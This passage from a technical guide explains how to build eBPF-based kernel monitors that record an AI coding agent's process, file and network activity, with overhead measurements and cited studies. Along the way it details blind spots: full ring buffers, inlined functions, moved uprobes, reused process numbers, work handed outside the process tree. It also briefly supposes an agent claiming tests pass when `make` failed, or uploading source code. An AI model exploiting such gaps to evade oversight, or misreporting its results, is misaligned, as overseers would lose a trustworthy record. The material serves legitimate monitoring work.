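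Each netstacklat measurement took about 225 nanoseconds, compared with just over a microsecond for most of the tools that pass every event to user space. On a heavily loaded web server, netstacklat reduced the number of requests per second by less than 2%, while the other tools reduced it by 17–42%. This comparison somewhat overstates netstacklat's advantage, because two of the other tools are debugging tools that normally probe many more kernel functions. But when one of these, pwru, probed nearly the same functions as netstacklat, its eBPF programs still used about twice as much processor time. At Cloudflare, which delivers web content for other companies, netstacklat used about 0.04% of the servers' processor capacity at the busiest site. It was measuring only two services there, at one of the four measurement points.

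Totals can show that something changed without showing why. On one Cloudflare server, the typical wait rose over three hours from less than 0.3 milliseconds to more than 2, while the number of requests and processor use stayed about the same. The number of network reads rose fivefold. From another kernel counter, the researchers inferred that the kernel had failed to merge the small packets of one large transfer, but they could not check this in the histograms, which did not record individual packets. *eBeeMetrics* (Ibnath, Rezvani and Wong, 2026) describes a tool that keeps more detail by passing a measurement of each request to user space and calculating the totals there. This preserves a history of requests but adds work as their number grows.

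Whether a single event shows up in a total depends on how the monitor groups events. If it counts all connections together, the test program's connection to an unknown server might change the total from 211 to 212, and nobody would notice. If it counts them by program and address, the same connection creates a new row with a count of one. Grouping by container is also useful. Jnagal, Eranian and Rogers (2019) described how Google both samples the whole machine, then tries to attribute the results to containers, and keeps separate counts for each container while it runs.

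However, narrow categories need more memory, and too many of them can cancel the savings. DCPI had this problem in 1997. Its kernel driver used a table to count repeated samples with the same process number, instruction address and event type before passing them on, which usually reduced the data by a factor of 20 or more. But when Anderson and colleagues tested it on the compiler `gcc`, with 56 files each compiled in a new process, the slowdown rose to between 4% and 10%. Samples from a new process matched nothing in the table, so DCPI kept removing old entries to make room. A coding agent's builds also start many short processes, so a monitor should count by program name rather than process number where it can.

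### Combining the methods

DCPI also combined sampling with complete recording. To interpret a process number and an instruction address, the observer must know which program was loaded at that address. DCPI therefore recorded every program load and, when it started, scanned the processes already running. In a typical week-long run, it failed to identify only 0.05% of samples.

A similar division works for an agent. The monitor should record an event in full if a single occurrence could change the observer's view of the run and such events are rare enough that recording them all adds little overhead. Process starts, new outgoing connections and file deletions usually qualify. The monitor should count frequent events, such as packets and reads from files that are already open, and sample them when the totals need explaining. It should also take one snapshot at the beginning, because hooks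 cannot record the start of a process that was already running.

Suppose a build makes 200,000 reads and starts 50 processes in one second, and that recording or counting each event takes about as much processor time as Sundberg and colleagues measured for packets. By this rough estimate, recording every read would use about 20% of a processor core, while counting the reads would use about 4.5%. Recording all 50 process starts would use about 0.005%.

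Events that are both frequent and consequential are difficult to monitor. One read of a password file may matter a lot, but it is one read among hundreds of thousands. A filter in the kernel can help. Google uses one to study locks, which stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. According to TFiR's *How Google Uses eBPF to Troubleshoot Production Systems at Scale*, the filter collects a call stack only when a program waits for a lock longer than a set threshold. A file monitor could similarly record every opening of a file in certain directories and count the rest separately for each directory. Someone has to choose the directories to record in advance and will probably forget some, but the separate counts give the observer a chance to notice unexpected activity in the others.

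## Attaching probes inside the kernel

Filters and counters like these run inside the kernel, where one bad memory write can crash the whole machine. A monitor can use a recording tool built into the kernel, load a kernel module, or load an eBPF program. Houssel and colleagues compared these three approaches with `ptrace` and file-system snapshots. They considered how easily each moves between kernel versions, how much it slows the machine, how much it can record, how likely it is to destabilise the kernel, and how well it protects the record from tampering and loss.

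Built-in tools, such as the audit system behind `auditd`, are safe because kernel developers review every change to them. But the review takes time, so users must do most fine-grained filtering outside the kernel, after the tool has recorded the event. These tools are also less efficient when events keep arriving quickly, because developers designed them for debugging and targeted audits. A kernel module is code compiled separately and loaded into the running kernel. It is fast and can record almost anything, but it bypasses the kernel developers' review and depends so closely on the kernel's internals that each kernel version needs its own build.

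An eBPF program also loads into a running kernel, but the kernel checks it first. Houssel and colleagues conclude that, of the five approaches, only eBPF fully meets their standards for speed, coverage and safety. How well it does on the other two properties depends on the hook it attaches to.

### From source code to a running probe

eBPF is an instruction set for an imaginary processor with eleven registers and a small stack. Linux has supported it since version 3.18, released in December 2014. Programmers usually write eBPF programs in C. The one below would record the file name in line 5 of the invented log, where the compiler's helper `cc1` opened `src/date.c`. It leaves out the header and licence lines.

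```c
struct event { u32 pid; char program[16]; char file[256]; };

struct {
    __uint(type, BPF_MAP_TYPE_RINGBUF);
    __uint(max_entries, 1 << 20);
} events SEC(".maps");

SEC("tracepoint/syscalls/sys_enter_openat")
int on_open(struct trace_event_raw_sys_enter *ctx)
{
    struct event *e = bpf_ringbuf_reserve(&events, sizeof(*e), 0);
    if (!e)
        return 0;
    e->pid = bpf_get_current_pid_tgid() >> 32;
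    bpf_get_current_comm(e->program, sizeof(e->program));
    bpf_probe_read_user_str(e->file, sizeof(e->file), (void *)ctx->args[1]);
    bpf_ringbuf_submit(e, 0);
    return 0;
}
```

The first line lists the contents of each record. The next block creates a ring buffer, a fixed area of memory (here one megabyte) that the kernel fills and then reuses from the start. The second `SEC` line names the hook, at the beginning of the `openat` call. The function `on_open` reserves space for a record, fills in the process number, program name and file name, and submits the record.

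Gbadamosi and colleagues describe how such a program gets from source code to the kernel. The steps for this one would be:

1. The compiler `clang` translates the C code into eBPF instructions and adds a compact description of the program's data types.
2. A loader, usually a library inside the monitor, creates the ring buffer and passes the program to the kernel through the `bpf` system call. If the program reads the kernel's own data structures, the loader first adjusts it to their layout in the running kernel.
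3. The kernel's verifier checks the program and rejects it unless it can establish that the program is safe.
4. A compiler inside the kernel turns the accepted program into machine code, mostly one instruction for one, and makes the result read-only.
5. The loader attaches the program to its hook.
6. When `cc1` calls `openat`, the kernel reaches the hook and runs `on_open` before continuing with the call.
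7. The monitor's reader, an ordinary process, takes the record from the ring buffer and stores it.

In step 6, `cc1` waits only for `on_open` to finish. The eBPF program can call only an approved set of kernel helper functions, such as the five here whose names begin with `bpf_`. The set depends on the type of program.

The attachment normally lasts only as long as a process holds a file descriptor for it. If the monitor crashes, the kernel closes the monitor's file descriptors and detaches the program, so recording stops while the agent keeps working. The monitor can prevent this by pinning the attachment, giving it an entry in a special file system. If the monitor then crashes, a pinned program that counts events still keeps its totals up to date, but one that writes to a ring buffer eventually fills it because nothing is reading from it.

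The ring buffer is a type of map, the shared data structure that also holds counters. The Linux kernel documentation's *BPF ring buffer* explains how records pass from the kernel to the reader. The buffer is mapped into the reader's memory, so the reader doesn't need a system call for each record. Records arrive in the order in which programs reserved space for them, even when the programs ran on different processors. An older design had a separate buffer for each processor, so a process's exit could appear before its start. The kernel wakes the reader only if the reader had already caught up, which saves work under load. When the buffer is full, the reservation fails immediately. The program above then returns without delaying the agent, but the event is lost.

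### What the verifier guarantees

The verifier first checks the program's possible sequences of instructions for endless loops and for code that can never run. It then simulates the program one instruction at a time. For each register, it tracks whether it holds a number or a pointer, which values a number could have, and how much memory a pointer may access. When it cannot tell whether a condition will be true, it simulates both branches.

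In the program above, `e` is either a valid pointer or null after the reservation. The line `if (!e)` handles the null case, so the verifier can treat `e` as valid in the rest of the program. Without that line, the verifier would reject the program, because writing through a null pointer is an invalid memory access. It would also reject the program if `bpf_ringbuf_submit` were missing, since every path has to submit or discard the space it reserved.

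These checks are meant to ensure that a program stays within the memory it is allowed to use, does not reveal kernel addresses to user space, releases what it acquires, and ends. A program can also hold only one lock at a time, so two programs cannot block each other by each holding a lock the other needs.

To make sure that programs end, the verifier limits how many instructions it will explore across all paths. Kariuki, Martin and Fetzer (2026), in *Extending eBPF observability to Non-standard execution environments*, give the limit as one million. Branches inside loops can use up this limit quickly. A loop that runs twenty times and contains one unpredictable condition has 2^20 possible paths, or just over a million. The verifier can skip a path that reaches a state equivalent to one it has already found safe, but it still rejects some harmless programs for exceeding the limit. Kariuki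 and colleagues had to split a program of about 2,100 lines into parts to get it accepted. A monitor is therefore easier to build if its kernel programs only select and copy data and leave interpretation to the program that reads the data.

The guarantee depends on the verifier being correct. Gbadamosi and colleagues, who describe Linux 6.7, note that nobody had comprehensively proved that it is, although other researchers had proved the soundness of the part that tracks ranges of numbers. The verifier's code is large and changes with every kernel release, and an error in it could let an unsafe program through.

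Even a correct verifier doesn't check whether the record is right. A program can pass every check and still copy the wrong field. It can also lose a count when two processors update a counter at the same moment, unless the programmer uses an atomic instruction (one that no other processor can interrupt). The verifier also accepts slow programs, as long as they end. It can't ensure that every event reaches the reader, because a program may find the buffer full. In the example, the verifier requires the line that exits without recording the event when this happens.

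### How each hook diverts the kernel

A tracepoint is a hook that kernel developers place in the source code, for example at the start and end of each system call. When no program is attached, the hook is an instruction that does nothing. Attaching a program replaces this instruction with a call to a general dispatcher, which copies a fixed set of arguments into a record and passes it to every attached program. Developers try to keep tracepoints unchanged between kernel versions, so a monitor that uses them should rarely need repair.

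A kprobe can go on almost any kernel instruction. *Kernel Probes (Kprobes)*, by Keniston, Panchamukhi and Hiramatsu, explains that the kernel saves a copy of the instruction and overwrites the original with a breakpoint. When a processor reaches the breakpoint, it interrupts its work and saves its registers. The kernel runs the attached program, executes the saved copy of the instruction, and continues with the next one. It uses the copy because briefly restoring the original, though simpler, could let another processor pass the same point without triggering the probe.

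The interruption makes kprobes relatively slow. On some processors, the kernel can replace the breakpoint with a jump to a prepared piece of code, if no other code jumps into the bytes that the new jump overwrites. Keniston and colleagues report that an ordinary kprobe takes 0.5 to 1 microseconds on a typical 2005 processor, and an optimised one takes 0.07 to 0.1 microseconds.

The fentry and fexit hooks are at the start and end of kernel functions. Many functions begin with an instruction that does nothing, like the one at a tracepoint. To attach a program, the kernel replaces this instruction with a call to a trampoline, a short piece of code it generates for that function and program. The trampoline passes the function's arguments directly to the program, which avoids both the interruption of a kprobe and the general-purpose record of a tracepoint.

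Kprobes and fentry both depend on internal functions that kernel developers are free to change. According to *eBPF Hookpoint Gotchas* (Tarazi and Chaiehloudj, 2024), renaming a function makes the attachment fail with an error, which is easy to notice. If the function's arguments change, the probe can keep running and record garbage. A compiler can also inline a function, copying its instructions into the functions that call it. The original may still exist, in which case the probe attaches normally but never runs for the inlined copies.

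Probes on a function's return can also miss events when they use the kprobe mechanism. The kernel replaces the function's return address and stores the real one in a slot until the function returns. By default, it reserves twice as many slots as the machine has processors, with a minimum of ten. A machine with 24 processors would have 48 slots, so if 60 processes were waiting inside the same function, the kernel would miss 12 of the returns. It counts these misses, and a monitor should report the count along with its record.

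Linux Security Module (LSM) hooks run where the kernel decides whether to allow an operation. Security systems such as SELinux use them to enforce rules, but an eBPF program can use them only to record operations. It attaches through a trampoline, as with fentry, plus a short detour through the kernel's security code. If the program reads arguments at system-call entry, they may differ from those the kernel acts on. At an LSM hook, it reads them later, after the kernel has made its own copy.

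LSM hooks are also more stable than internal functions. Linux 6.14 has 265 LSM hooks and 407 system calls, so monitoring the hooks usually produces fewer events. But several system calls can lead to the same hook, and then you can't tell from the record which one the program used. The hooks also don't cover all activity. Houssel and colleagues cite research on Linux 4.3 that found some ways of passing data between processes with no LSM hook, though kernel developers have since added some of the missing hooks.

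A uprobe puts a breakpoint in a user-space program or library. The processor has to enter the kernel to run the eBPF code and then return to the program. Uprobes are useful for data that the kernel never receives in readable form, such as text before encryption. But the kernel places the breakpoint at a fixed position in the file, so if an update moves the function, the probe remains at the old position and may stop recording without warning. Tarazi and Chaiehloudj recommend watching the library files and reattaching the probes after each update.

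### How long each event takes

The *eBPF overhead benchmark* tests these hooks. It comes with Cloudflare's ebpf_exporter, a program that collects measurements through eBPF. The benchmark repeatedly requests the current process's ID, and each request took 117 nanoseconds without a probe. The test ran on Linux 6.5-rc1 in a QEMU virtual machine on a 2020 MacBook Air with an M1 processor. The uprobe test used a small C function instead, and ran on Linux 6.7-rc3 on the same hardware. The table shows the time each hook added, first with an empty eBPF program and then with one that counted events in a map by process, program name and a random number.

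| Hook | How it diverts execution | Empty program | Counting in a map | Likely to break when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracepoint | Call to a general dispatcher | 15 ns | 96 ns | Rarely; developers keep it stable |
| fentry | Call to its own trampoline | 24 ns | 103 ns | The kernel function changes |
| Kprobe | Breakpoint, or a jump where possible | 137 ns | 229 ns | The kernel function changes |
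| LSM hook | Trampoline inside the security code | Not tested | Not tested | Rarely; more stable than kernel functions |
| Uprobe | Breakpoint in a user program | About 1,670 ns | About 1,810 ns | Someone updates the program or library |

Once the eBPF program does some work, the choice between a tracepoint and fentry hardly matters. The gap between these and kprobes may be smaller on an Intel or AMD server, because Keniston and colleagues list the faster jump only for the x86 family, and the M1 is an Arm processor. Uprobe times also vary between machines. Kariuki and colleagues measured a minimum of 509 nanoseconds on an Intel Xeon 6787P with Linux 6.0, less than a third of the MacBook figure. Uprobes are still the slowest hooks. According to GitLab's *Measure uprobe overhead to support safer instrumentation decisions*, kprobes and tracepoints can have as little as a tenth of the overhead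 of uprobes.

These times make it possible to set a budget before building anything. The share of one processor core that a monitor uses is

share = events per second × seconds per event

If each event takes 1 microsecond to handle, a monitor handling 50,000 events a second uses 0.05 seconds of processor time every second, or 5% of one core. One microsecond is a reasonable planning figure because it is close to what Sundberg and colleagues measured for most tools that pass on every event. If the eBPF program only counted events, it would use about 0.5% of a core with a tracepoint, 1.1% with a kprobe and 9% with a uprobe, based on the times in the table.

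On a 24-core server, 5% of one core is only about 0.2% of the machine's capacity. But the eBPF program runs while the process that triggered it waits. If a single-threaded compiler caused all 50,000 events, a second of its work would take 1.05 seconds, even if other cores were idle. The reader can run on another core, so it doesn't have to delay the compiler.

### The test with connections, files and processes

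Houssel and colleagues tested the hooks on three more realistic tasks, using a 24-core machine running Debian 12 with Linux 6.1. One task made 50,000 web connections to a local server, another wrote 50,000 files of 512 KB each, and the third ran the small command `echo` 50,000 times. The observed programs ran in Docker containers. For each hook, the researchers compared processor time with and without tracing, averaged over ten runs after ten warm-up runs. Every eBPF program recorded the same process details and used the same maps and reader.

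They attached programs to system calls and to the security checks deeper in the kernel. The table shows the extra processor time when the programs ran only at the start of each call or check.

| Position and hook | Connections | Files | Processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| System call, fentry | 0.76% | 8.12% | 1.15% |
| System call, tracepoint | 1.43% | 8.63% | 1.22% |
| System call, kprobe | 1.66% | 9.10% | 1.30% |
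| Security check, fentry | 0.82% | 7.01% | 1.04% |
| Security check, LSM hook | 0.89% | 7.27% | 1.13% |
| Security check, kprobe | 1.10% | 8.99% | 1.10% |

Overhead depended much more on the type of event than on the type of hook. At the system calls, changing from a kprobe to fentry reduced the overhead for files from 9.10% to 8.12%, while the overhead for process starts was little more than 1% with any hook. One reason is that the programs at the system calls had to examine all 100,000 file openings to find the 50,000 that created a file, whereas the hook at the security check ran only for the creations. This suggests looking for a hook that matches the event of interest before looking for the fastest way to attach to it.

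Here fentry was faster than tracepoints, the reverse of the MacBook result. The two tests used different processors and kernels, and the speed differences were mostly small in both, so stability is a better reason for choosing between fentry and tracepoints. Each figure covers only one kind of event. A monitor that records files, processes and connections together would add more overhead, as would one that records every read and write.

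The programs in this table recorded that a call had started, but not whether it succeeded. Filling in the "result" column of the invented log requires a second program at the end of the call. The first program stores the arguments in a map, and the second reads them and adds the result. This roughly doubles the work per event. At the security checks, adding the second program raised the overhead of fentry to 1.22% for connections, 10.01% for files and 2.04% for processes, and the overhead of kprobes to 1.40%, 12.99% and 2.10%.

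An LSM program can avoid the second attachment. If it is last in the chain of security modules, the kernel runs it only after all the others have allowed the operation. Its overhead therefore stays at the values in the table, lower than that of fentry or kprobes when they also capture the result. Houssel and colleagues recommend LSM hooks for this reason. They want to build a provenance graph (a record of which process created or changed what) that contains only operations that happened.

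If an AI agent tries to open a file that it has no right to read, the refusal could be the most informative event in the run, but an LSM program at the end of the chain may never record it. The security modules may also allow a connection that then fails because the server is down, so permission doesn't show that an action succeeded. Recording both attempts and results requires programs at the start and end of the system call, which adds overhead. A good compromise is to do this only for a few important calls, such as those that open files in protected directories or connect to the network.

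### Filtering events in the kernel

A server usually runs much more than the agent being monitored. The monitor can select the agent's events before the eBPF program runs, inside the program, or in user space after the program has recorded everything.

To select events before its program runs, a monitor relies on control groups, or cgroups, which the kernel uses to manage sets of processes together. Each container has its own cgroup. Since Linux 6.0, a monitor can attach an LSM program to a single cgroup, so events elsewhere on the machine don't trigger it. The other hooks can't do this, so their programs have to compare each event's cgroup number with that of the cgroup being monitored.

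Houssel and colleagues tested this by running each container twice and tracing only one of the two copies.

| Hook and filter | Connections | Files | Processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSM hook, before the program runs | 0.69% | 7.89% | 0.45% |
| LSM hook, inside the program | 0.85% | 8.55% | 0.85% |
| LSM hook, in user space | 1.65% | 9.55% | 1.66% |
| fentry, inside the program | 0.81% | 8.43% | 0.57% |

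Filtering in user space was the slowest because the programs also recorded every event of the second, unwanted container. This doubled the number of records, and on a host with twenty equally busy containers it would multiply them by twenty. Filtering inside the program avoids the extra records but, like event sampling, still takes a little time per unwanted event. That overhead is small enough to accept in exchange for being able to use any hook.

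An agent on a laptop may have no container of its own, in which case the monitor can follow its process tree. The monitor stores the harness's process number in a map, and a program that runs whenever a process is created adds every child whose parent is already in the map. The other programs look up each event's process number in the map before recording the event. In the MacBook test, a simple map update added about 20 nanoseconds to an empty program, so this lookup should add little delay. The method misses work that the agent hands to a process outside the tree, such as a job scheduled for later. A cgroup filter can also miss that job if the scheduler runs outside the container.

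Events that a kernel filter rejects can't be recovered, whereas a user-space filter can keep the full record for later. When an agent's behaviour is still unfamiliar, recording a few sessions broadly may help show what to filter out.

### Thirteen existing tools

Houssel and colleagues also examined thirteen tools that record kernel activity and concluded that most cannot guarantee an intact and complete record, because many depend on arguments read at system-call entry and many lose events. Eight of the tools are research systems for provenance: SPADE, CamFlow, Winnower, Trace, ProvBPF, Clarion, ConProv and eAudit. The other five are general recorders: `auditd`, LTTng, Sysdig, Tracee and Tetragon.

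The researchers measured losses by using tasks that generate a known number of events. For example, the process task creates 50,000 processes, so a record with only 5,000 of them has lost 90%. They ran the five provenance systems whose code is public, each with its default settings in a virtual machine.

eAudit was the only one of the five that lost no events in any of the tasks. It uses tracepoints to record 81 system calls, and its overhead was 5.9% for connections and 12% for files. It was also the only one that did not build a graph while recording. It writes a plain stream of events in a compact format and leaves connecting them for later.

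The other four lost between 90% and 100% of the events in most tasks. CamFlow added 55% overhead for connections and 45% for files, but lost about 95% of the events in two of the three tasks. ConProv lost more than 97%, although it monitored only nine places in the kernel. A tool that drops most of its records avoids the work of storing them, so low overhead doesn't show that a monitor is efficient unless someone has also counted the missing events.

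These tasks produced events as fast as the machine allowed, while an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model. Losses in ordinary sessions would probably be lower, but a large build could come close to the test conditions. The general recorders also lost many events when they monitored a large number of system calls.

For an agent in a container, Tetragon and Tracee look like the most practical starting points. Their developers still maintain them, unlike seven of the eight research systems, and both can filter by container inside the kernel. Anyone who adopts one should begin with a short list of events and repeat the researchers' check on their own machine. The check takes a few minutes and involves running `echo` 50,000 times in the agent's container, then counting the process starts in the record. A count below 50,000 would reveal a problem before anyone needs the record as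 evidence.

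## Recording process, file and network activity

A short list of events is useful only if each record has the fields that connect it to the others. The observer has to choose these fields before the run, because the kernel discards most details of a process soon after it exits, and a file's name may change. Houssel and colleagues recorded the process and thread numbers, the user, the program name and the cgroup number with every event in their tests. Those fields identify the process, but an observer also needs to know what it did and to which file or server.

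### Process creation, program start and exit

Starting a program on Linux usually takes two steps. The parent process calls `fork` or `clone`, and the kernel creates a child that runs a copy of the parent's program. The child then calls `execve` to load a different program. In the invented log, process 4127 was briefly a second copy of the harness before line 2.

A monitor that records only `execve` misses child processes that never load another program. A Python script can divide its work among several such children, and the files they open would then appear under process numbers with no recorded origin. One process can also load several programs in turn while keeping its process number, as shells often do with the last command they run. Agent-Warden, the monitor that Cui and colleagues built, therefore treats each program load as a new version of the process and links it to the previous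 version.

The exit event records when a program ended and its exit status, a number that is zero by convention when the program succeeds. In the invented session, the harness ran `make test | tail -20`. A shell normally reports only the status of the last program in a pipeline, so the harness receives a zero from `tail` even if the tests fail. A monitor that records each exit separately also captures the non-zero status of `make`, which an observer can compare with the model's claim that all tests pass.

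Each time a program starts, the monitor should record the full path of the program file, the arguments and the working directory. The short program name in the earlier eBPF example holds at most 15 characters, and a process can change it.

Another common mistake is to confuse a process with its threads, the parts of it that run side by side and share its memory. Inside the kernel, "PID" means the number of a thread, and the process number is called the "TGID" (thread group ID). A monitor that identifies programs by the kernel's PID records a program with several threads as several programs. The kernel's exit hook also runs once for each thread, so a monitor that stops following a process at the first exit may lose track of a program that is still running.

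Hooks are much better than polling for recording all of these events. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) measured how often a collector that polls the process list detected a short-lived child process. A child that lasted about 16 milliseconds was detected in 18 of 30 runs when the collector polled every 20 milliseconds, and in none when it polled every 500 milliseconds. Dividing the child's lifetime by the polling interval predicts about 25 of 30 for the faster rate. The collector probably did worse because scheduling delays made the actual intervals longer than intended.

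A process missing from the record can also produce a false link. Wong and Chen's software can match a command in the harness's log to a process if exactly one process fits. When they removed the true process from a test record and left a similar one, the software could match the command to the wrong process.

### Following every descendant and container

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, point out that a working agent is often a tree of processes. Shells, browsers and tool servers run below the harness. Tool servers are separate programs that offer the agent extra tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. A monitor that follows only the harness's process number would record lines 1 and 8 of the invented log and miss the other six.

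Pirch and colleagues had to solve this problem when they tested attacks on the four OpenClaw-style agents. They wanted to detect an action's effects, such as a change to a protected file, immediately, because a later action could undo them.

Containers made this harder. When an agent runs a `docker` command, the command sends a request to the Docker daemon, a background program that starts the container's processes under a different parent. Those processes therefore don't appear in the agent's process tree, which ends at the `docker` command.

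Pirch and colleagues hooked all the system calls that create processes, so the monitor followed each new child. The monitor also tracked every Docker-related command on the machine. They report that this worked for all the combinations of agents, sub-agents and tools in containers that they tested, but do not give a count of missed events. Each agent had a virtual machine to itself, so the monitor could safely treat all Docker activity as the agent's. On a shared server, the same rule would include other people's containers. The simplest way to avoid this is to give the agent its own virtual machine or Docker daemon. Otherwise, the monitor has to link each new container's cgroup to the command that requested it.

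The monitor should record the parent's process ID when the kernel creates the child. If the parent exits before the child, the kernel gives the child a new parent, often the service manager `systemd`. A monitor that looks up the parent after that would record `systemd` as the child's origin.

Process numbers can also create false links because the kernel reuses them. The traditional Linux limit is 32,768, although many systems now set a higher one. Under the old limit, the test that starts `echo` 50,000 times would exhaust the numbers and make the kernel reuse them. If the monitor missed the exit of the compiler, process 4131, and the kernel later gave that number to someone's mail program, the monitor would add the mail program's activity to the agent's record.

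Storing the start time with the process number prevents this confusion, since two processes with the same number cannot run at the same time. Agent-Warden offers two ways to remember which processes belong to an agent. One is an eBPF map keyed by process number, where Agent-Warden must delete each entry when the process ends. The other attaches the information to the kernel's data structure for the process, so it disappears when the process ends. The map also works on older kernels.

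A process in a container has another process ID, visible only inside the container. A process listed as 12 in a harness log might be 48213 in the host monitor's records, so a monitor on the host should store both IDs.

### File events and file identity

The main file events are opening, reading, writing, renaming and deleting. The monitor should record each attempt and its result. Compilers, for example, look for header files in one directory after another, and most of these attempts fail. If the monitor recorded only the attempts, the compiler would seem to have read dozens of files that do not exist. The result should include the error code, since "no such file" is routine during a build, while "permission denied" may be worth investigating.

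A program can open a file without reading or writing anything. Wong and Chen's more detailed Linux collector records successful openings and the type of access requested, but not the bytes read or written afterward. Agent-Warden waits for each system call to return. It counts a read or write only if the kernel transferred at least one byte, and a rename only if the kernel reported success. The type of access is still worth recording, because a program can empty a file by opening it with a particular flag, even if it then writes nothing.

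Reads and writes identify a file by its descriptor, so the monitor has to track which file each descriptor refers to. Programs can duplicate descriptors, and child processes inherit them. If the model had requested `make test > log.txt`, the shell would have opened `log.txt` before loading `make`. The test program could then write its results to `log.txt` through an inherited descriptor without ever opening the file. A monitor that records only file openings would miss those writes. Bao and colleagues therefore hook the calls that duplicate descriptors.

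A path alone does not identify a file. Which file the path in line 5, `src/date.c`, refers to depends on the working directory, and the same path can refer to different files inside a container and on the host. Two paths can also lead to the same file. The inode number, which identifies the file system's entry for a file, is more reliable because it stays the same when someone renames the file. Inode numbers are unique only within one file system, so the monitor also needs the device number. File systems also reuse inode numbers after deletions, much as the kernel reuses process numbers.

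The inode alone is not enough either. Many editors save a file by writing a new temporary file and renaming it to the old name, which keeps the path but changes the inode. An observer who follows only the inode would lose track of `date.c` at the first save. The monitor should therefore store the path as the program gave it, the full path, the device number and the inode number.

Saving this way also removes the old version without a delete call, so a monitor that checks only for delete calls would miss the removal. A delete call itself removes only a name, and the contents remain as long as the file has another name or a process still has it open.

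Many operating systems can also notify a program when a file in a chosen directory changes. These notifications need no kernel programming, but the ones that Wong and Chen's portable collector uses do not identify the process that made the change. They show that a file changed during the agent's session, but not whether the agent changed it.

### Following data from one process to another through a file

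Process trees and file events are most useful together, because an agent can influence a program that it never started. Agent-Warden follows this influence by putting a mark on processes and files. Let m(x) be 1 if x has the mark and 0 if it doesn't. The observer starts by marking the agent's own process, and the monitor then applies four rules, in which ∨ means "or":

- **Creation:** when a process creates a child, m(child) becomes m(child) ∨ m(parent). Loading a new program leaves the mark unchanged.
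- **Writing:** when a process successfully writes to a file, m(file) becomes m(file) ∨ m(process).
- **Reading:** when a process successfully reads a file, m(process) becomes m(process) ∨ m(file).
- **Exit:** when a child exits, m(parent) becomes m(parent) ∨ m(child).

Agent-Warden attaches its mark to a file's inode, so renaming the file does not change the mark. It also sends a record of every relevant event to a separate program, which builds the provenance graph.

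Cui and colleagues tested these rules on a script that writes a file, renames it and exits before an unrelated process reads the file. The table shows the marks at each step of their example.

| Event | Rule | What gains a mark |
|---|---|---|
| The agent (process 1001) starts `agent_task.sh` (1002) | Creation | 1002 |
| The script writes `intermediate_config.tmp` | Writing | The file |
| The script starts `mv` (1003) | Creation | 1003 |
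| `mv` renames the file to `target_cpuinfo` | None | Nothing; the file keeps its mark |
| `mv` and the script exit | Exit | Nothing; their parents already have marks |
| An unrelated script, `file_monitor.sh` (1005), starts `cat` (1004) | Creation | Nothing; 1005 has no mark |
| `cat` reads `target_cpuinfo` | Reading | 1004 |
| `cat` exits | Exit | 1005 |
| One of the newly marked processes writes `monitor.log` | Writing | `monitor.log` |

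A process tree alone would have ended at `mv`. The marks connect the agent to `monitor.log`, even though the agent did not start the program that wrote that file. In one run, a background process tried to read a marked file tens of seconds after the agent's main work had ended, and Agent-Warden still connected the attempt to the agent.

The researchers ran the scenario 30 times with each of the two ways of storing marks, on both an x86-64 computer and an ARM64 computer. They inspected every graph by hand and found the complete chain in all 120 runs. Because they had written the scenario in advance and knew which graph to expect, the runs show that the monitor repeats one result reliably, but not how often it would miss a connection or draw a false one while an agent works freely on a busy machine. Monitoring increased the running time by 0.2% to 3.5%.

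False connections seem likely because the rules are designed to mark too much. The exit rule marks a parent even if it never used its child's output, and marks are never removed. If a backup program reads one file that the agent wrote, the program and every archive it writes afterwards are marked. A mark therefore means only that the agent may have had some influence. With several agents on one machine, an observer would also have to trace the graph back to identify which of them was responsible.

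Agent-Warden's rules do not cover deletion or network connections, so a monitor for a coding agent would have to record these separately.

### Connections and the names behind them

A program usually looks up a server's name, such as `api.example.com`, receives one or more numeric addresses, and connects to one of them. The `connect` call contains only the address, and large hosting companies serve many unrelated sites from the same addresses, so an observer who wants the name has to record the lookup too.

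The name of the remote service can matter more than anything else in the network record. Canale and Soulis tested two simple rules for finding agents on Windows, both of which look for a program that has an encrypted connection and runs a shell. They ran 12 artificial agents and nine harmless programs, three of which behaved just like agents but contacted ordinary services instead of AI providers. Each rule flagged those three and a routine software installation. The researchers' own detector, which also identifies the remote service, flagged none of the nine. Its perfect score overstates its accuracy because they had used some of these cases to correct it, but the simple rules could not distinguish an agent from a program that behaved identically.

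Their detector gets server names from the computer's cache of recent lookups, which is convenient but unreliable for long connections. In a test, agents each kept one connection to an AI provider open for six minutes while the detector scanned every 15 seconds. Once the cache entry expired, the detector could no longer name the server, even though the connection was still open. This happened within a minute for OpenAI and within about five minutes for the other three providers. Across all runs, the detector named the server in 168 of 288 scans.

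A monitor can record each DNS lookup when it happens and attach the domain name to the connections that follow. On Windows, Microsoft's monitoring tool Sysmon can record process starts, connections and lookups, including the process that made each lookup. On Linux, programs often send lookups through a local background service. A monitor that records only packets leaving the machine will attribute those lookups to the service instead of the programs that made them.

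The first message of an encrypted connection has traditionally included the server's name in readable form, so an observer can also learn the name there. A newer standard, Encrypted Client Hello, hides the name, but Canale and Soulis note that the server's IP address and any unencrypted DNS lookup remain visible.

A network connection attempt can succeed or fail, as an attempt to open a file can. Many programs ask the kernel to start connecting without waiting for the result, so the system call returns while the attempt is still pending. Wong and Chen's Linux collector keeps pending and failed attempts separate from successful ones. To record how a pending attempt ended, the monitor needs a later event from the kernel's network code.

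The monitor should also record connections within the machine. A harness may send its requests to a model running on the same computer, or to a local relay that forwards them to a provider. Recording only outside traffic would miss the entire exchange with a local model, and the connection between the harness and a relay.

When a connection closes, the monitor should record its duration and the number of bytes sent in each direction. In line 7 of the invented log, the test program contacted an unknown server. If it sent 1 KB and received 400 KB, it probably downloaded something, such as the table of time zones. If it sent 2 MB and received 1 KB, it may have uploaded the source code. Byte counts are less helpful for detecting the upload of small secrets, since a password fits in any request. They are also of little use on the connection to the model's provider, where large uploads are normal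 because the harness sends the whole conversation each time.

Each recorded time needs a clear definition. Sundberg and colleagues separately measure when the kernel has data ready for a program and when the program reads it, because the second time also includes any delay in the program.

### What encrypted traffic still reveals

Even when the content is unreadable, the sizes, directions and times of packets can reveal which language model is in use and what kind of task it is doing. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, sent 60 prompts to each of ten language models, 100 times per prompt. They trained a classifier on the traffic, excluding addresses and content. It identified the model with 97.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. It also sorted prompts into six categories, such as mathematics or code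 generation, with 76.7% accuracy. For teams of agents, it identified which of ten types of task they were doing with up to 90.7% accuracy.

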